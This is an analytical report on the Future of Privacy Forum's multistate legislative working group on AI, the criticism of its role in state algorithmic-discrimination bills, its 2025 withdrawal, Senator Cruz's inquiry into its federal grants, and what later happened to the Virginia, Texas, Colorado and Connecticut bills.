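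Suppose a company finds that its hiring software marks down applicants with career breaks and so rejects more women. It fixes the software in three weeks and reports the fix. The defence gives the company good reason to look for such problems, because finding one does not automatically expose it to a penalty. But the fix does not help the women whom employers have already rejected, though they might still have a claim under existing discrimination law.

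The Consumer Federation thought the defences in the drafts were too broad. SIIA wanted state laws to align with NIST's framework, while Consumer Reports asked Maryland lawmakers to remove a similar bill's exemption for companies that conformed to the framework. The critics had a good case for treating compliance as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, because a company can follow NIST's procedures in full and still sell a discriminatory product.

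On enforcement, Abbate asked for trade secret protection and for limits on the attorney general's power to demand data from developers on the basis of their technical documentation. The Consumer Federation asked for more enforcement resources and, like EPIC, for a private right of action. The framework and Connecticut's bill already left enforcement to the state, which was close to industry's position, and this is probably why Abbate's written testimony does not mention private lawsuits.

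Rice and colleagues had described possible compromises, such as giving companies time to fix a violation before anyone could sue, requiring proof of injury, or letting the right to sue expire after a set period. Some legislators went further, as in a Hawaii bill that would have let people seek up to $10,000 per violation, plus punitive damages.

Although FPF hoped for convergence, Hester, a member of the steering committee, departed from the common model by including a right for consumers to sue deployers in her Maryland bill. In *Testimony in Support of SB936* (2025), she told a Senate committee on 27 February that the bill most closely followed Virginia's model and had loopholes that "would allow industry to not comply with large portions of it". She asked the committee to consider the advocacy groups' amendments.

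## The campaign against FPF in 2025, its withdrawal and what followed

The public campaign against FPF began three days before the hearing. On 24 January 2025 Adam Thierer asked Polonetsky on social media what part FPF had played in promoting the state bills. Thierer was a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. His question drew the "neutral facilitator" reply, according to a news article excerpted by the R Street Institute. In February two other critics made more detailed accusations, and by the end of the month FPF had left the working group.

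### Ball's argument and the European AI Act

Dean Ball had been writing about FPF since late 2024. In an essay that autumn in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that TRAIGA had come out of a process led by FPF and that a "well-funded, sophisticated organization" had drafted its core. He offered no direct evidence of who wrote the text. He relied mainly on the fact that four members of the steering committee had produced similar bills within a year: Maldonado in Virginia, Rodriguez in Colorado, Maroney in Connecticut and Capriglione in Texas.

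On 13 February, Ball (2025) made a fuller and more careful case in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*. He now thought it impossible to say who had led the creation of the bills, but found it hard to believe that FPF had been entirely neutral.

He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination, and that the bills often used identical language. His own list of states supports a weaker claim. It names twelve states considering such bills in 2025, plus Colorado, which already had a law. Six of the committee's ten legislators came from those thirteen states, and the other four came from Alaska, Florida and Minnesota.

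Even so, six of the nine states with a legislator on the committee had a bill or law of this kind, compared with seven of the other 41. The working group probably did help the model to spread, as its founders largely intended. But legislators who were already writing AI bills were also the most likely to join a committee on the subject, and Maroney and Rodriguez had been exchanging ideas before the group existed. The pattern would be much the same whether FPF had influenced the lawmakers' bills or only arranged speakers for them.

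Ball also noted that FPF staff had written supportive op-eds and that legislators had thanked them in public. The op-eds are better evidence. Rice (2024) wrote in the Connecticut Mirror on 6 May 2024 that SB 2 could make Connecticut the first state with a comprehensive framework for high-risk AI, setting "a standard for other states to follow". Rice was FPF's lead contact for the working group, and SB 2 was the group's chairman's bill.

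For the rest of his case, Ball compared the text of Virginia's 2025 bill, HB 2094, with that of the European Union's AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on high-risk ones. It exempts systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" and, in the next exemption, those intended to "improve the result of a previously completed human activity". The Virginia bill had both exemptions in the same words, so somebody plainly copied the European text or another bill that had copied it. Ball also compared the provisions on impact assessments. They cover similar ground, such as the system's purpose, its risks and the oversight of its use, but he acknowledged that they were not the same.

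The copied passages are exemptions, however, so they reduced the number of systems the Virginia bill would cover. One was also broader than the European original. Suppose software compares a recruiter's decisions with her past choices and flags an applicant she rejected against her usual pattern. The European exemption applies only if the software is not meant to replace or influence her finished assessment without proper human review. The Virginia wording that Ball quoted has no such condition, so an employer could have claimed the exemption even if the software automatically reversed her decision.

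Other parts of the bills were American in origin. Ball himself traced the concern with algorithmic discrimination to American universities, journalists and activists, and then to the Biden administration. He also thought the bills went further than Europe by exposing developers to negligence claims just as the EU was backing away from its own plan for AI liability. "European-style" fairly describes the bills' structure and some of their wording, but it describes their central duty poorly.

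Ball's argument was weakest in linking the text to FPF. He pointed to FPF's prominent presence in Europe and concluded that its role was, in many ways, to help export European technology regulation to state legislatures. But the AI Act was public, so any legislative aide could copy it, and trade associations knew it well enough to cite its exemptions in their own testimony.

Ball wrote that nearly all the big technology companies funded the group, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he did not claim that any of them supported the bills. The consumer groups thought industry had too much influence over the texts, whereas Ball objected that the bills would cost too much for what they achieved. He cited an estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that the AI Act could add as much as 17% to a company's spending on AI, though 5% to 15% was more usual. The estimate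 was made for a different law, before ChatGPT, and Ball offered it only as a rough figure.

### The federal grants

Joe Lonsdale focused on FPF's government money in a February op-ed for Fox News (2025). He called FPF a "government-funded nonprofit" and wrote that federal agencies had "obligated" nearly $5 million to it across fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025. He also wrote that nonprofits like it were "busy drafting state bills" that mirrored President Biden's agenda, but he gave no evidence of the drafting, which Polonetsky had denied in January.

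Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, which sells data and AI software, and the venture capital firm 8VC. He also chairs the Cicero Institute, a policy group that works nationwide. Fox News listed these roles below the op-ed. He argued that the bills would burden start-ups and entrench large companies. An investor in start-ups stands to gain if such bills fail, which is a reason to check his figure but not to dismiss it.

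Polonetsky replied on 25 February that over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector. At first sight, this conflicts with the $5 million figure, which would be about a quarter of FPF's combined revenue for 2023 ($9.1 million) and 2024 ($9.9 million).

The word "obligated" may explain the difference. An agency obligates money when it commits it to an award, and it often pays the money out over several years as the recipient does the work. If private sources supplied over 90% of FPF's revenue in both 2023 and 2024, government money came to less than $1.9 million for the two years together. Impala's figure for 2024, which put government grants below 5% of revenue, lowers that ceiling to about $1.4 million. For both men to be right, FPF must still have had more than $3 million of the awards to count as income at the end of 2024. That is possible with multi-year awards, but it is a large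 share to have outstanding, and Lonsdale did not break his total down by award. Each man also chose the measure that suited him, since a total of three years' commitments makes the government money sound larger than a share of annual income does.

The purpose of the money matters more than the total. Two of the awards can be identified because Senator Cruz later cited their award numbers, though not their value. They came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy, and FPF announced them in February 2024, five months after the working group first met. The NSF award was for a research network on "Privacy Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics", which lets researchers study data without exposing the people in it. This agrees with FPF's statement, in which Polonetsky wrote that the government contracts paid for work on such technologies and for training on cross-border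 data flows. He denied that grants had paid for the working group or for FPF's other work on state legislation.

Lonsdale was right that FPF had advertised the grants as supporting Biden's executive order on AI. But that order consisted mainly of instructions to federal agencies, and neither he nor Cruz produced evidence that FPF spent grant money on the state bills.

### FPF's reply and withdrawal

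The rest of Polonetsky's statement dealt with Texas, Europe and the running of the group. He wrote that FPF "did not play any role" in TRAIGA and had taken no position on it. He said Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group whose former head, Brooke Rollins, was by then President Trump's agriculture secretary. If so, Ball's earlier claim that FPF had drafted the core of the bill looks doubtful.

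But "any role" is too strong. FPF had listed TRAIGA as one of the two texts for comment at the January hearing, and TRAIGA's sponsor sat on the steering committee. The bill also shared terms with the Connecticut and Colorado bills, including "substantial factor", so the discussions FPF organized may well have influenced it even if FPF's staff never worked on the draft.

Polonetsky also denied that FPF worked to import European-style regulation, and he agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not suit the United States. Ten months earlier, when SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate, FPF had written that the bill would be the first American law on private-sector AI of "comparable scale to the EU AI Act". Its praise for the bill makes its effort to distance itself from Europe in 2025 look like a change of tone, although praising a bill on that scale does not amount to importing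 European law.

His claim that lawmakers drove the agenda is easier to accept. It matches the procedure FPF published in October 2024, and none of the three critics gave an example of FPF overruling the steering committee or setting a topic for it.

Polonetsky ended by announcing that FPF would withdraw. He did not want "misperceptions" about the working group to damage FPF's broader standing as a non-partisan organization. This reason is believable because FPF needs companies and officials from both parties to attend its meetings, and Republicans now controlled the White House and Congress. The withdrawal left the lawmakers without a secretariat four weeks after the hearing, while many legislatures were in session.

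FPF's departure did not satisfy the critics, who objected mainly to the bills. The next day, in *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2*, Thierer (2025) asked a Connecticut committee co-chaired by Maroney to reject the senator's new bill.

### Senator Cruz's letter

On 7 April 2025 Ted Cruz took up the case in a letter to Polonetsky, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published. Cruz was planning federal legislation modelled on Congress's 1998 moratorium on internet taxes, so he was in direct conflict with state lawmakers who wanted their own AI rules.

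He alleged that FPF had used federal grants to promote Biden's AI policy and had then tried to hide it. He also wrote that members of the steering committee had introduced bills "to address FPF priorities like disparate impact and discrimination". For this he cited FPF's comments on Connecticut's SB 2, dated 28 February 2024, and Rice's article on Colorado's law, dated 17 May 2024. Both came too late to support the claim. Maroney had introduced SB 2 three weeks before FPF commented on it, and Colorado's governor had already signed that state's law when Rice's article appeared. FPF's comments could have affected later amendments to SB 2, but not Maroney's decision to introduce it.

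In another footnote, Cruz listed the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance". He cited nothing to show what the assistance was, and only Colorado's measure was a law.

His evidence about the grants was stronger. In the title of its February 2024 press release, FPF had originally written that the grants would "Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence". By April 2025 it had changed this to "Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" and, according to Cruz, removed the references to equity from the text. He cited an archived copy from 8 December 2024 that still had the old title, and Lonsdale had noticed the change by mid-February 2025, so FPF edited the page between those dates. Cruz placed the edit after 20 January, when Trump revoked Biden's order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. FPF had two such grants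 and therefore an obvious reason to make the change then, though the archived copy alone does not establish the date. In his statement, Polonetsky promised that FPF would be "fully transparent" and did not mention the edit.

This was the best-documented part of Cruz's complaint, and it had little to do with the working group. In the accompanying Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, his office stated as fact that FPF had used federal money to lobby for state AI laws and called FPF a "key player" in creating TRAIGA. In the letter itself, Cruz only wondered "to what extent" the grants had influenced FPF's work in the states.

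He gave FPF two weeks, until 21 April, to answer. He asked for the names of its registered lobbyists and of everyone who had worked on the two grants or with the working group. He also asked for a list of every web page that FPF had changed since 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, and for its communications about the grants and about Trump's orders. Finally, he wanted a list of all the working group's meetings since January 2024, with the names of the participants. A complete list would have given Cruz the membership that FPF had declined to publish and shown which companies and advocates had spoken to the lawmakers. No reply from FPF and no finding by the committee appears to be public.

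### The working group without FPF

The lawmakers continued their work for at least some months. In May 2025 the House of Representatives took up a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Hester said members of the working group were preparing an open letter against it, and that she was approaching the Republicans who had signed the group's December letter, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Maldonado thought the proposal was part of an industry effort to kill the state bills.

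The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget package on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Capriglione had told Cruz's staff that he opposed it. He, Hester and Monique Priestley, a Democratic representative from Vermont, said in Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) that the group would meet the next day. Priestley said the members would discuss the group's formal structure, which suggests that the group had not settled on a replacement for FPF four months after FPF withdrew. She also thought the fight over the moratorium had brought legislators of the two parties closer together.

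That autumn Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum for legislators and their staff. Kshirsagar (2025), in *The State AI Policy Forum*, announced the first meeting for 26 September. The design resembled that of FPF's working group, with a neutral venue, a steering committee of state legislators to guide the choice of topics, and the Chatham House Rule. But a university hosted it, attendance was by invitation, and participants could use what they heard without attributing it to anyone, whereas FPF had asked its participants not to share details at all. Kshirsagar described the aim as "knowledge building rather than outcomes" and did not mention a model bill.

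The forum is best seen as a separate body that took on some of the same work. Kshirsagar did not mention FPF or the working group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a "new multi-state legislative group" that would give lawmakers "a fresh start". Some of the same people may attend, but Princeton's announcement did not name the legislators on its committee. It is also unclear whether the working group still meets.

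FPF went back to analysing state AI bills from the outside. Its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), updated every Thursday, follows the progress of chatbot bills. State legislators introduced nearly 100 of them that year. FPF and the privacy association IAPP also presented a joint survey of federal and state law at a 2026 summit of the law firm FKKS (2026). They used the phrase "Chatbots, Chatbots, Chatbots" in their slides to sum up the year's major new AI laws.

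### What happened to the bills

The four best-known bills had mixed fortunes:

- **Virginia:** Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025.
- **Texas:** Capriglione replaced TRAIGA on 14 March 2025 with a far narrower bill, which became law that June and took effect in January 2026.
- **Colorado:** The legislature replaced its 2024 law with a narrower one in May 2026, after a work group convened by Governor Jared Polis had proposed a revised framework, as the National Law Review (2026) reported.
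- **Connecticut:** The Senate passed Maroney's bill again in May 2025, but it did not become law. In April 2026 the Senate passed a different bill, SB 5, which covers chatbots and discrimination in employment, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Miller Backs AI Safety Bill to Protect Families* (2026). This is almost certainly the new AI law that Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* later reported Connecticut had enacted.

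The Texas rewrite came 17 days after FPF withdrew, and the Virginia veto followed soon after, but none of the reports on these bills attributes the outcome to FPF's departure. There were other pressures before FPF left. Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed Colorado's law in 2024, and a state task force reported on 30 January 2025 that there was still "firm disagreement" over the meaning of "substantial factor".

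In February 2025 Ball predicted that within a year or two AI would be the most heavily regulated general-purpose digital technology in American history. Broad bills like the EU's AI Act have instead become rarer, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), as legislators have turned to separate bills on particular harms. But concern about consequential decisions has persisted. In June 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird told businesses in its review *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) to expect growing obligations when they use AI in employment, housing, finance and health care.
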